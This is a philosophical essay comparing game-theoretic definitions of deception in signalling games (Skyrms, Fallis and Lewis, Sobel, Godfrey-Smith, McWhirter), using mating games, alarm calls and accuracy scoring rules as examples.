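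The replies are right about Kant, whatever we call signal 1. His argument is about lies, which work only if the hearer believes them. In the four-state game, the receiver's response is already the best response to a sender who pools the states, and it would still be the best if he understood her strategy perfectly. So this equilibrium, in which everyone is vague, doesn't show that universal lying could be an equilibrium.

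Other work has kept the question open. In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, a thesis that Skyrms supervised, McWhirter proposes a different definition that accounts for the population in which the signalling occurs. McWhirter also finds that this definition permits universal deception in equilibrium. In *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, Martínez (2015) presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without destroying the transfer of information.

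Skyrms later developed an account on which signals can be false. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) distinguish what a signal means from the information it carries. On their account, its meaning comes from how it is used when sender and receiver have common interests. An alarm call means that there is a predator because of how animals use it when they all benefit from fleeing, so a bird that gives the call to scatter its rivals sends a false signal. This holds even in species where most alarm calls are false.

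The later account fits the ordinary idea of a lie much better, but it is little help with universal deception. If a signal gets its meaning from honest use, some senders must use it honestly now or have done so in the past. Signal 1 in the three-state game has no such use, since females send it only in the two states where their interests and the males' diverge. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their proposal doesn't determine what a signal means when its conditions don't hold, so it gives no grounds for calling signal 1 false.

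## Deception as making the receiver's beliefs less accurate

Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal misleads the receiver and benefits the sender, but they reject his measures of both. They argue that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall, and that a benefit counts only if it explains why the sender uses the misleading signal. Under this definition, pooling in the three-state game is not deceptive, but a slightly different equilibrium is.

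### The shell game

A street performer hides a ball under the second of three cups and lets you turn one over. You pick the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities for the three locations go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). Your probability for the first cup, which is empty, has gone up. You have therefore received misinformation by Skyrms's measure, even though all you have done is correctly rule out the third cup.

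When an amphibious female sends signal 1 at the sender's best equilibrium, the male's probabilities change exactly as yours do in the empty cup case. Fallis and Lewis conclude that if the empty cup doesn't mislead you, her signal doesn't mislead him. Unlike the cup, the female benefits from what she leaves out, but her benefit makes no difference to how his probabilities change.

Skyrms's measure also gives odd results when evidence arrives in stages. Suppose state 1 is true and some evidence moves the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation, because state 2 has become more likely. More evidence then moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is also misinformation, because state 3 has become more likely. Yet the two steps together have made the true state more likely and both false states less likely, which is an improvement even by Skyrms's measure.

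### Measuring inaccuracy

To replace Skyrms's measure, Fallis and Lewis turn to formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, which has several measures of how far a set of probabilities is from the truth. Two of the best known are the Brier rule and the logarithmic rule. If state i is true and bᵢ is its probability, they give the inaccuracy as

Brier rule: (1 − bᵢ)² + the sum of bⱼ² over all the false states j

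Logarithmic rule: −ln bᵢ

Both scores are zero when the true state has probability 1, and higher scores are worse. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true state. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, and is worse when that probability is concentrated on one false state.

Before the amphibious female signals, the male's Brier inaccuracy is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67. After signal 1 it is (1/2)² + (1/2)² + 0², or 0.50. His logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 1.10 to 0.69. By both measures, signal 1 brings the male closer to the truth, so it isn't misleading and can't be deceptive.

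Fallis and Lewis use this result to reject Skyrms's example of universal deception. Every other example is ruled out too, as long as the receiver's probabilities correctly reflect the sender's strategy and the accuracy measure meets a standard requirement, which Lewis and Fallis call strict propriety in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*. Under strict propriety, if you use your own probabilities to calculate the expected inaccuracy of different sets of probabilities, your own must have the lowest. Otherwise you could expect to become more accurate by changing your mind without any new evidence.

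When a receiver updates on a signal, his new probabilities match the actual frequencies of the states in which the sender uses that signal. Under any strictly proper measure of inaccuracy, such as the Brier or logarithmic rule, these probabilities have a lower expected inaccuracy than his old ones, where the expectation is calculated with the new probabilities. The signal therefore makes him more accurate on average across those states, so it can't mislead him in all of them.

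### A signal that misleads in equilibrium

Some signals in the three-state game do mislead the receiver. Fallis and Lewis's example is the equilibrium described earlier in which terrestrial females send A with probability 7/9 and amphibious females with probability 2/9. When an amphibious female sends A, the male's probabilities become (7/9, 2/9, 0). He is worse informed overall by both rules, because the true state has become less likely, even though the signal has correctly ruled out state 3. The Brier inaccuracy rises from 0.67 to 1.21, and the logarithmic inaccuracy from 1.10 to 1.50.

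Fallis and Lewis also give an argument that doesn't depend on either rule. They compare both sets of probabilities with a third, (2/3, 1/3, 0). This is more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0), because the true state has a higher probability and neither false state does. But it is no more accurate than the original (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The true state has the same probability in both, and the rest is concentrated on one false state instead of being spread over two. Epistemologists disagree about whether this concentration reduces accuracy, but it isn't an improvement on any measure they have proposed. So (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than the probabilities the male started with.

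There are many equilibria like this. Suppose terrestrial females send A with probability x and amphibious females send it with probability y, where x and y are both between 1/5 and 4/5, and both types send B the rest of the time. The male goes to the beach after either signal, and every female gets her maximum payoff. Whenever x is more than twice y, A misleads the male if an amphibious female sends it.

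### Where the measures disagree

Fallis and Lewis stay neutral between the accuracy measures, which they can do because the measures agree about their examples. A small change to the strategies makes the measures disagree about whether a female misleads the male. If terrestrial females send A with probability 3/5 and amphibious females with probability 2/5, the male's probabilities after A are (3/5, 2/5, 0). When the female is amphibious, the probability of the true state rises from 1/3 to 2/5, so the male's beliefs become more accurate by the logarithmic rule. By the Brier rule, their inaccuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.72 because he now gives one false state a probability of 3/5.

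The rules can even disagree about whether ruling out a false state makes beliefs more accurate. Lewis and Fallis give the example of a detective who thinks that Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder, with probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. Tom did it. The detective finds evidence that clears Harry but doesn't favour either of the other two, so the probabilities become 1/4, 3/4 and 0. The Brier inaccuracy rises from 1.10 to 1.13, while the logarithmic inaccuracy falls from 1.95 to 1.39.

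Lewis and Fallis reject the Brier rule because it can count ruling out a false hypothesis as a loss of accuracy. They argue that clearing an innocent suspect is progress, and that much of science consists of eliminating false hypotheses one at a time. But if a detective starts with many suspects and thinks each innocent one is three times as likely to be guilty as the real culprit, then by the Brier rule every elimination except the last makes the detective's beliefs less accurate.

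The same numbers could arise in the three-state game. Suppose terrestrial females are rare, with prior probabilities of (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), and terrestrial and amphibious females pool as before. After signal 1, the male's probabilities are (1/4, 3/4, 0). He expects a payoff of 8 on the beach, 7.5 in the water and 2.5 on land, so the sender's best equilibrium survives. But by the Brier rule, a terrestrial female now misleads him with a signal that means only "terrestrial or amphibious". The claim that pooling isn't deceptive therefore depends either on the states being equally likely or on rejecting the Brier rule.

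There is good reason to side with Lewis and Fallis about this case. If the female is terrestrial, the signal sends the male to the beach, where he gets 8, instead of to the water, where he would get nothing. Under the Brier rule, the signal therefore misleads him in the state where it helps him most. Accuracy and payoff differ, and better information can lead to a worse result by bad luck. But it would be strange to call a signal deceptive when it rules out a falsehood, favours neither of the remaining possibilities and leads the receiver to a better act.

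Epistemologists continue to defend the Brier rule. In *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, Jeffrey Dunn replies that some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others, so eliminating one may shift probability to another that is further from the truth. According to Lewis and Fallis, he also argues that concentrating probability on a single falsehood makes the detective less accurate. They answer that the evidence multiplied the probabilities of Tom and Dick by the same factor, so it can't have favoured the falsehood. In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park objects to measuring the effect of evidence by this factor. Park also shows that the general idea behind Lewis and Fallis's argument, that evidence favouring the truth over every falsehood is an improvement, can be made precise in another way, which the Brier rule satisfies.

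Attempts to derive a measure from more basic principles haven't settled which measure is right either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two derivations that lead to the Brier rule alone and another that allows a family of measures.

### A benefit that explains the signal

Fallis and Lewis argue that even a signal that clearly misleads may be a mistake on the sender's part, and they use signal A in their two-state game as an example. In state 2, the sender uses A and B with probability 3/8 each and C with probability 1/4. She earns 4 from A, 0 from B and 12 from C. Because A earns less than her average of 4.5, it becomes rarer. Her strategy is also not part of an equilibrium, because she would gain by sending C more often in state 2.

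It is less clear that A must eventually die out, because whether it spreads depends on how often the sender uses C. Suppose she still sends A with probability 3/8 in state 2, but sends C with probability 1/5 and B the rest of the time. Her average payoff is now 3.9, and A earns 4, so A spreads. If she sends C with probability 2/5 instead, the receiver's probability for state 2 after C exceeds 0.6. His best response to C is then act 2, which gives her nothing in state 2, so A becomes her best signal. A earns 4 and misleads the receiver to the same extent in both of these cases and in the original one. If a benefit counts whenever it makes the signal spread, A is deceptive in these two cases and an accident in the original.

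In the (7/9, 2/9, 0) example, Fallis and Lewis's main evidence of benefit is that the arrangement is an equilibrium and gives the sender her maximum in every state. Selection therefore doesn't work against the misleading signal, but it doesn't favour it either, because A and B both earn 10. The females would also get 10 if they pooled, which would mislead nobody. Fallis and Lewis consider the objection that the population then reaches a particular equilibrium by accident, and reply that many of the equilibria contain misleading signals. This makes such signals unsurprising, but it doesn't show that females send them because they mislead.

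An equilibrium of the two-state game makes the problem clearer. Suppose the sender uses A with probability 0.55 in state 1 and 0.45 in state 2, and B otherwise. After either signal, the receiver's probability for state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, so he chooses act 3, as he would without a signal. The sender always gets 12, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When she sends A in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the signal is misleading by any measure. The example therefore passes the tests that Fallis and Lewis apply to their own example.

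But the signals in this equilibrium don't affect what the receiver does or what either player gets, so the sender's maximum payoff doesn't result from misleading him. Fallis and Lewis's informal definition says that the sender "benefits from misleading" the receiver, which suggests that the misleading must produce the benefit. The sender's high payoff in an equilibrium where she misleads the receiver isn't enough to show that it does.

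### Deception outside equilibrium

Fallis and Lewis's other example of deception fits their definition better. It is a new mating game, again with three equally likely types of female and with the sender's payoff first:

| | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Amphibious | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The players' interests are very close, because every female would get her maximum payoff if the male knew her type, and so would he. But suppose the females have so far evolved only two signals. Terrestrial females send signal 1, and amphibious and aquatic females both send signal 2. After signal 2, the male expects a payoff of 6 from the beach and 5 from the water, so he goes to the beach, where an amphibious female gets only 2.

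If an amphibious female sends signal 1 instead, the male takes her for a terrestrial female and goes to dry land. She gets 5 and he gets nothing. Amphibious females who do this have more offspring, so the practice spreads. Once they do it two times out of seven, the probabilities after signal 1 are again (7/9, 2/9, 0), which are less accurate than the prior when the female is amphibious. Signal 1 earns her 5, more than the 2 she gets from signal 2, because the male treats her as terrestrial. The average for amphibious females is 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 2, or about 2.9, so selection favours the misleading signal.

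Skyrms's definition doesn't count this case as deception. An amphibious female would get 10 under full disclosure, so by his baseline she doesn't benefit from a signal that earns her 5. Fallis and Lewis conclude that his definition is too narrow as well as too broad. The baseline gives the wrong result here because she has no signal that would reveal her type. If she didn't mislead the male, she would have to send signal 2, which earns her 2.

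The practice also stops being misleading as it spreads. If a share y of amphibious females send signal 1, the probability that its sender is amphibious is y/(1 + y). By the logarithmic rule, the signal misleads the male only until half of them send it, because beyond that point he gives the true state a higher probability than he did before the signal. By the Brier rule, it misleads him until about 73 percent of them send it. When all of them send it, his probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in the shell game. The amphibious females still get 5 and the male still gets nothing from them, but by this definition the signal is no longer deceptive.

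Fallis and Lewis accepted a similar conclusion about the predatory firefly, whose flash no longer misleads males once the mimicry has reached equilibrium. They later revised their account in *Animal deception and the content of signals* so that mimicry does count as deception.

They also acknowledge that both halves of their definition are incomplete. Without an agreed measure of accuracy, they can't say exactly when a signal is misleading. And because a sender may benefit in several ways that don't always coincide, they have no single test for whether a misleading signal is an accident. They argue that we can still recognize clear cases, in which the accuracy measures agree and something evidently keeps the signal in use. The new mating game is such a case at the stage they describe. The (7/9, 2/9, 0) equilibrium meets the first requirement, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second.

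### Comparing a message with the alternatives

So far, a signal has counted as misleading if it makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate than they were before. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) instead calls a message deceptive if another message the sender could have sent would have led the receiver to more accurate beliefs.

To make "closer to the truth" precise, let μ(m) be the receiver's probabilities after message m. In a given state, m is deceptive if there is another message n such that

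μ(m) = p μ(n) + (1 − p) ρ

where p is less than 1, μ(n) gives the true state some probability, and ρ is a set of probabilities that gives it none. In other words, the beliefs that m produces are a mixture of the beliefs that n would have produced and beliefs that exclude the truth.

Suppose terrestrial females in the three-state game send A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, and amphibious females do the reverse. The male's probabilities are then (5/9, 4/9, 0) after A and (4/9, 5/9, 0) after B. If an amphibious female sends A, the probability of her true type rises from 1/3 to 4/9, so the male's beliefs become more accurate by both the Brier and the logarithmic rule. But B would have raised the probability of her true type to 5/9. The probabilities after A equal 4/5 of the probabilities after B plus 1/5 of (1, 0, 0), which is certainty that she is terrestrial, so A is deceptive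 by Sobel's definition.

The table applies both approaches to an amphibious female who sends A, when terrestrial females always do the reverse. The prior's inaccuracy is 0.67 under the Brier rule and 1.10 under the logarithmic rule.

| How often amphibious females send A | Probabilities after A | Misleading by the Brier rule? | Misleading by the logarithmic rule? | Deceptive for Sobel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
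| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | No (0.50) | No (0.69) | No |
| 4/9 | (5/9, 4/9, 0) | No (0.62) | No (0.81) | Yes |
| 2/5 | (3/5, 2/5, 0) | Yes (0.72) | No (0.92) | Yes |
| 2/9 | (7/9, 2/9, 0) | Yes (1.21) | Yes (1.50) | Yes |

In every row the male goes to the beach and both players get the same payoffs. Skyrms's definition counts A as deceptive in all four.

Sobel gives two reasons against using prior beliefs as the baseline. First, a message could count as deceptive even if every message led to the same beliefs, so that the sender had no influence over them. Second, if the receiver interprets messages badly enough, the sender might have no way to avoid deceiving him. On Sobel's own definition, a sender with finitely many messages always has one that isn't deceptive. These are good reasons if the definition is meant to decide what to blame a sender for. They matter less in the games above, where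 neither problem can arise because the receiver updates correctly on the sender's strategy.

Sobel's approach also fits how regulators think about advertising. He notes that under US Federal Trade Commission guidelines, leaving out information can be deceptive. By his definition, a seller who tells buyers half of what they need to know deceives them if she could have told them everything. A definition that compares buyers' beliefs with their prior beliefs wouldn't count this as deception, because the buyers are better informed than before.

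Sobel's definition is hard to apply because it depends on which messages were available and what the receiver would have made of them. At the sender's best equilibrium, an amphibious female who sends signal 1 isn't deceptive by this definition if the only alternative is signal 2, which would convince the male that she is aquatic. But signal 1 would become deceptive, with no change in anyone's behaviour, if there were also a third signal that no female ever sent but that males would take as proof that the sender is amphibious. She wouldn't want to send it, because the male would go to the water and she would get 2 instead of 10. This result makes sense for people who share a language, because the sender could have said what she was. But if an animal's signals get their meaning only from use, there may be no fact about what an unused signal would convey.

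Sobel's definition of deception doesn't mention the sender's benefit, so it doesn't by itself distinguish deception from error. He uses a separate term, bluff, for a deceptive message that the sender would not have chosen if the receiver had already known the state. The term is useful for poker, where a large bet with a weak hand loses money against an opponent who knows the cards. But in the cheap-talk games discussed here, a receiver who knows the state ignores all messages, so no message is worse for the sender than any other and none can be a bluff.

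He also separates deception from damage. A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an act that was better for him in that state. In the 5/9 example, a terrestrial female who sends B is deceptive, because A would have made her true type look more likely. But B isn't damaging, because the male would also go to the beach after A, and after the aquatic females' signal he would go to the water, where he would get nothing. A message can also be damaging without being deceptive. In Crawford and Sobel's game with a bias of 0.05 and three messages, a sender who observes 0.48 sends the top message, and the receiver chooses about 0.73. The middle message would have led him to choose 0.30, which is closer to 0.48, so the top message is damaging. But it isn't deceptive, because the middle message would have falsely convinced him that the state was below 7/15 (about 0.47).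 He would have done better on that occasion if she had misled him, although on average he does much better with these messages than with none.

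## Deception as a use that would destroy trust or departs from the norm

So far, whether a signal misleads has depended on how the receiver's resulting beliefs compare with those he held before or would have held after a different signal. Two other proposals define deception by how one use of a signal relates to its other uses. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a use is deceptive if making it more common would lead receivers to stop responding as they do. McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, suggests that a sender deceives when she uses a signal differently from the rest of the population and benefits from doing so.

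### Uses that keep a signal going

One of Godfrey-Smith's examples is a male vervet monkey who gives false alarm calls to delay a rival's arrival. The calls work because vervets also give them when there is a predator, and fleeing may then save a monkey's life. Godfrey-Smith calls these true alarms the maintaining uses of the signal, because they are why the practice of calling and fleeing persists. False alarms are non-maintaining uses. They exploit the response and would destroy it if they became common enough.

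He concludes that neither type of female deceives at the sender's best equilibrium in the three-state game. Males go to the beach after signal 1 because both types send it, so neither type takes advantage of a response that only the other sustains.

Fallis and Lewis turn the idea into a test that applies to a signal, a state in which the sender uses it, and the receiver's current response to it. The sender's use of the signal in that state is non-maintaining if using it more often there would at some point make a different response better for the receiver. Neither the sender's benefit nor the accuracy of the receiver's beliefs is part of the test.

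To see how it works, suppose that fleeing costs a monkey 1 unit of food, while staying put when there is a predator costs him 100. He should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above 1/100. A predator is nearby on one occasion in a thousand, and the caller always gives the alarm then. She also gives it on a share y of the safe occasions. After a call, the probability of a predator is

P(predator | call) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999y)

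The probability that a call is real stays above 1/100 until y reaches about 0.1, when there are 99 false alarms for every real one. Beyond that point, the monkey does better to ignore the call. The false alarms are therefore non-maintaining, and they are deceptive by Godfrey-Smith's definition even while they are rare.

### Frequent deception that leaves trust intact

Martínez challenged this link between deception and undermining with his 2015 games, in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as you like while information still passes. The alarm example, which isn't one of his, gives a similar result if the chance that a predator is nearby is changed to 2 percent. The probability of a predator after a call then can't fall below 2 percent, however many false alarms there are, so fleeing is always the monkey's best response to a call. This holds even if the caller gives false alarms on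 99 percent of safe occasions, which makes about 98 percent of all calls false. The monkey also still learns from the caller's rare silences that he can safely stay and eat.

Each of these false alarms makes a predator seem more likely when there is none, and the caller gets food because the other monkey runs away. It would be odd to deny that she deceives him just because it would be too dangerous for him to stop listening. Yet the false alarms count as maintaining uses under Fallis and Lewis's test. Godfrey-Smith could reply that they don't maintain anything, since the receiver loses a meal each time and gains no reason to keep responding. On this reading, a use would be deceptive if it doesn't help sustain the practice, whether or not it could ever end the practice.

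Martínez and Fallis and Lewis also disagree about what it takes to undermine a signal. According to Fallis and Lewis, Martínez calls a use of a signal non-maintaining only if the receiver would treat all signals alike if the sender made that use every time. Fallis and Lewis require only that the receiver change his response to the signal in question. In one of Martínez's games, constant use of a signal in one state would lead the receiver to abandon his old response to it, though he would still distinguish between signals. Martínez presents this game as deception without non-maintaining uses, but Fallis and Lewis reply that the use is non-maintaining. Their standard is more sensible where there are many signals, because enough lies could make one kind of promise worthless without leading anyone to ignore everything else that people say.

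### Two counterexamples from the mixed equilibrium

Fallis and Lewis nevertheless reject Godfrey-Smith's definition. Both of their main counterexamples come from the mixed equilibrium of the three-state game. In this equilibrium, terrestrial females send A with probability 7/9 and B with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and the male goes to the beach after either signal.

When an amphibious female sends A, she makes her true type seem less likely, which Fallis and Lewis count as deception. Suppose amphibious females sent A more and more often, until they always sent it. The male's probability that the sender of A is terrestrial would fall from 7/9 to 7/16, which is still well within the range where the beach is his best choice. Because he would never change his response, Fallis and Lewis conclude that a use can be deceptive without being non-maintaining.

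An amphibious female who sends B, by contrast, misleads nobody. If amphibious females sent B with a higher probability y, the probability that a sender of B is amphibious would be y/(y + 2/9). This reaches 0.8 when y is 8/9, and beyond that the male does better to go to the water. The use is therefore non-maintaining although it isn't deceptive. Fallis and Lewis add that it wouldn't help to require the male to go back to what he would do without any signal, because he would go to the water then too.

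This male is listening more closely than before, although they describe him as having stopped listening. He goes to the water after B because B has become a reliable sign of an amphibious female. As amphibious females send B more often and A less often, A becomes a better sign of a terrestrial female. Once y exceeds 29/36, or about 0.81, the male takes the sender of A to dry land. If amphibious females always sent B, he would go to dry land after A and earn 10, and go to the water after B and earn 8.2 on average, compared with 8 at the beach. The females' candour would destroy the arrangement by giving the males better information.

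An easy repair would be to count a use as deceptive only if making it more common would lower the signal's value to the receiver and thereby change his response. False alarms in the first version of the predator example meet this condition, but the amphibious females' use of B doesn't.

The repair doesn't cover the amphibious females' use of A, but since they gain nothing by sending A instead of B, it is doubtful whether this is deception. Fallis and Lewis's new mating game is a better test, because in it an amphibious female does gain by sending the terrestrial females' signal. Even if all amphibious females sent that signal, dry land would be as good for the male as the water, so he would have no reason to change what he does.

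That result, however, depends on a tie that arises because the two types are equally common. If 30 percent of females were terrestrial, 35 percent amphibious and 35 percent aquatic, the male would do better in the water once more than six in seven amphibious females sent the signal. Terrestrial females would then fail to mate whenever they sent it, and would have to stop. When the types are equally common, the same behaviour does not undermine the signal. It is hard to see why such a small difference in how common the types are should decide whether an amphibious female deceives a male when the practice has only just begun.

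### False signals and withheld information

The reply that false alarms do nothing to sustain the practice depends on an account of which uses do sustain it. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) provide one in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, as part of a theory of what signals mean. They distinguish a signal's informational content, the probability of each state given the signal, from its functional content, which depends on the states that explain why senders and receivers keep using it. A vervet call might mean "snake" even if most of the calls are false alarms, because the real snakes make responding worthwhile.

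A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium that a selection process maintains, and only if the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. To find this content, Shea and colleagues compare each player's payoff with that player's silence baseline. A state counts towards the content if the sender uses the signal in that state and both players get more than their baselines. They weight each such state by the smaller of the two players' gains multiplied by the probability of the state given the signal, then scale the weights to add up to 1.

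In the three-state game, the baselines are 4 for the female and 6.7 for the male. At the sender's best equilibrium, signal 1 gives the female 10 and the male 8 in both state 1 and state 2, so each state has a weight of 1/2. The signal therefore means "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever a female sends it. Shea and colleagues call this strategic withholding of information and consider it quite distinct from deception, which they say requires false content. Signal A in the mixed equilibrium has weights of 7/9 and 2/9, so it also means "state 1 or state 2". An amphibious female who sends it says nothing false, so she doesn't deceive the male on this account, although she does on Fallis and Lewis's.

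Shea and colleagues illustrate genuine deception with a different mating game, in which males signal and females decide whether to mate. A quarter of the males are of high quality. The male's payoff comes first:

| | Mate | Don't mate |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2, so this isn't cheap talk. In one equilibrium, high-quality males always display, low-quality males display a third of the time, and females accept half of the males that display and none of the others. Half of the displaying males are of low quality, so the display's informational content rules out neither type. Its functional content, however, is "high quality". Without signals, a female would refuse every male and get a payoff of 1, and when she responds to a display, she gets more than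 1 only if the male is of high quality. A low-quality male who displays therefore sends a false signal. If the female accepts him, he deceives her. If she refuses, Shea and colleagues call it attempted deception.

This deception is also non-maintaining in Godfrey-Smith's sense. Females who see the display get an average of 1 from mating, exactly what they would get by refusing. If low-quality males displayed any more often, females would do better to refuse every male.

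The account has more trouble with danger signals. In the first version of the alarm example, a monkey without signals would always stay put and lose 0.1 on average. A monkey who hears a true alarm and flees loses 1, which is worse than that average because even escaping a predator is worse than never meeting one. By the formal definition, the alarm call therefore has no functional content and can't be false, although it is the sort of signal the definition should cover.

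Shea and colleagues run into a related problem with other costly signals, where both players can be worse off at an equilibrium than with no signals at all. They suggest a more local baseline but don't settle on one. The obvious choice for the alarm call is to compare the monkey's payoff with his payoff in the same state without signals. Fleeing raises his payoff by 99 when there is a predator and lowers it by 1 when there isn't. On this baseline, the call means "predator", so a call made when there is no predator is false.

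But in the three-state game, this change would make an amphibious female's use of signal 1 deceptive by Shea and colleagues' own standard. Without signals, the male would go to the water, where he gets 10 from an amphibious female (state 2). Signal 1 brings him to the beach instead, where he gets 8. State 2 would therefore no longer count towards the signal's content, and signal 1 would mean "state 1". An amphibious female who sent it would be sending a false message that benefits her and harms him. Shea and colleagues' verdict that she merely withholds information depends on comparing the male's payoff in state 2 with an average over all three states.

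### Departing from the population's use

McWhirter starts from the fact that receivers often can't tell senders apart. A receiver learns how senders use a signal on average and responds to that. If most people who say "I am innocent" are innocent, a guilty person can take advantage of the trust that the others have earned. McWhirter calls this misuse. Sender G misuses signal M in state S if both of these inequalities hold:

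P(S | M from G) > P(S | M from the population)

P(S′ | M from the population) > P(S′ | M from G), for some false state S′

The probabilities on G's side are those a receiver would have if he knew her personal strategy. The first inequality means that the receiver gives the true state too little probability because he takes her for an average sender. The second means that he gives some false state too much, which follows from the first because the probabilities sum to one.

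Misuse is deceptive if it also benefits the sender and harms the receiver. McWhirter measures both against the full-disclosure baseline, as Skyrms does.

Suppose that in the two-state game 90 percent of senders are honest, sending signal A in state 1 and signal B in state 2. The other 10 percent are rogues who always send A. The receiver can't tell which kind of sender he has met, so after A his probability for state 2 is

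(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 1/11

If the receiver knew that A came from a rogue, his probability for state 2 would remain 1/2. Both inequalities hold when a rogue sends A in state 2, because 1/2 is greater than 1/11 and 10/11 is greater than 1/2. The receiver chooses act 1, which gives the rogue 4 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver had known the state, he would have got 10 and the rogue would have got nothing. The rogue therefore deceives him, and also does so under the definitions of Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis, and Sobel.

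If a share r of senders are rogues, the probability of state 1 after A is 1/(1 + r). Act 1 remains the receiver's best response until this falls to 0.6, so he keeps trusting A until two thirds of senders are rogues. Average payoffs at different shares are as follows:

| Share of rogues | Probability of state 2 after A | Response to A | Rogue | Honest sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | Act 1 | 8 | 6 | 9.5 |
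| 50% | 0.33 | Act 1 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 0.47 | Act 3 | 12 | 6 | 6.2 |

The use of A in state 2 is non-maintaining, but the loss of trust doesn't deter rogues. When the receiver stops believing A, he chooses act 3, which gives a rogue a payoff of 12 in either state. Rogues do better than honest senders while he trusts A and better still once he doesn't, so they take over the population. Nobody then misuses A, so by McWhirter's definition the deception has ended.

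McWhirter's main example is chick begging in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a model in which a chick can sacrifice some fitness to signal need and a parent decides whether to give up food for it. Suppose half of all chicks are hungry, hungry chicks always beg, and well-fed chicks beg a quarter of the time. One in five begging chicks is then well fed. A chick that begs whether or not it is hungry misuses the signal, because the chance that it is well fed when it begs is one in two rather than one in five. But if every well-fed chick begs exactly a quarter of the time, none departs from the norm, and none deceives its parent.

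This makes the definition a poor guide to differences between species. Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016) describes an analysis of more than 100 studies covering 60 bird species. Chicks were more likely to exaggerate their need if they had siblings to compete with, or if their parents were likely to breed again, die or change partners. If all the chicks in one species exaggerate equally, that species has no deception by McWhirter's definition, even if its chicks are far less honest than those of another species.

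### Is a shared strategy never deceptive?

Fallis and Lewis object to this feature. If every female in the mixed equilibrium randomizes in the same way, an amphibious female who sends A isn't misusing it, yet they think she plainly deceives the male. The new mating game illustrates this better because the female's gain is clearer. If all amphibious females send the terrestrial females' signal two times out of seven, each of them misleads males and benefits from it, but none departs from the norm.

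McWhirter would answer that in such cases receivers have learned how senders use the signal, so nobody in a uniform population uses it misleadingly. This answer works well for signal 1 at the sender's best equilibrium, but less well when a signal points away from the truth. Poker players know that opponents bluff, and may even know how often, but a bluff can still deceive them.

Another reply draws on Fallis and Lewis's own remark that a population can follow a mixed strategy without any individual randomizing, because different senders may follow different fixed rules. The mixed equilibrium could arise if 5/9 of females followed the rule "A if terrestrial, B if amphibious", 2/9 sent A in both cases, and 2/9 sent B in both cases, with all aquatic females sending C. An amphibious female who sends A in both cases would then misuse it, because her own strategy warrants a probability of 1/2 that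 she is amphibious, while the male assigns only 2/9. McWhirter's definition would count her as deceptive, as Fallis and Lewis think it should.

But this reply implies that some truthful signals are deceptive. Under the same arrangement, a terrestrial female whose rule is "A if terrestrial, B if amphibious" also misuses A. A male who knew her rule would be certain of her type, but he actually gives it a probability of 7/9. She gets 10 instead of 2 and he gets 8 instead of 10, so she too deceives him by the definition, although her signal is truthful and makes him more accurate. Whether any of these females deceives the males also depends on whether they randomize individually or follow fixed rules, even though the males receive the same signals either way.

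McWhirter claims that universal deception is possible, and the same feature makes it so. In a simple example from the four-state game (again not McWhirter's own), half of the senders use signals A, B, C and D for states 1, 2, 3 and 4. The other half swap A with B and C with D. The receiver can't tell the two groups apart, so to him A and B each mean only "state 1 or 2", and C and D mean only "state 3 or 4". He chooses the compromise act each time, and every sender gets her maximum payoff. This is an equilibrium, and every signal in it is deceptive by McWhirter's definition, because each sender's private code would reveal the state exactly. It challenges Kant even less than Skyrms's example does, since the receiver is uncertain only because he doesn't know which code the sender is using.

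Fallis and Lewis similarly object that misuse is not enough for deception. Suppose the population's use of a signal moves the receiver's probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one sender uses it always and only in states 1 and 2. When she sends it in state 1, she misuses it, because her own strategy warrants a probability of 1/2 for that state and the receiver gives it only 2/5. But he gave that state 1/3 before, so her signal has brought him closer to the truth.

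A defender might say that people can deceive others by being more reliable than they seem. If poker players claim to hold an ace more often when they lack one than when they have one, a player who makes the claim only when it is true may win because nobody believes her. But her claim lowers the probability her opponents assign to the truth, so it also misleads them by Fallis and Lewis's definition. In their example, the signal raises that probability. Requiring a signal to mislead as well as depart from the norm would exclude their example, but the departure would then add little to the explanation of why a signal is deceptive.

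They also object that McWhirter adopts Skyrms's measure of benefit and so risks calling an accident deception. McWhirter could avoid this by asking whether the misuse gives the sender a higher payoff than following the norm would. In the rogue example it does, since a rogue gets 4 in state 2 and an honest sender gets 0. This advantage explains why rogues spread, whereas a comparison with full disclosure gives the same result only by coincidence.

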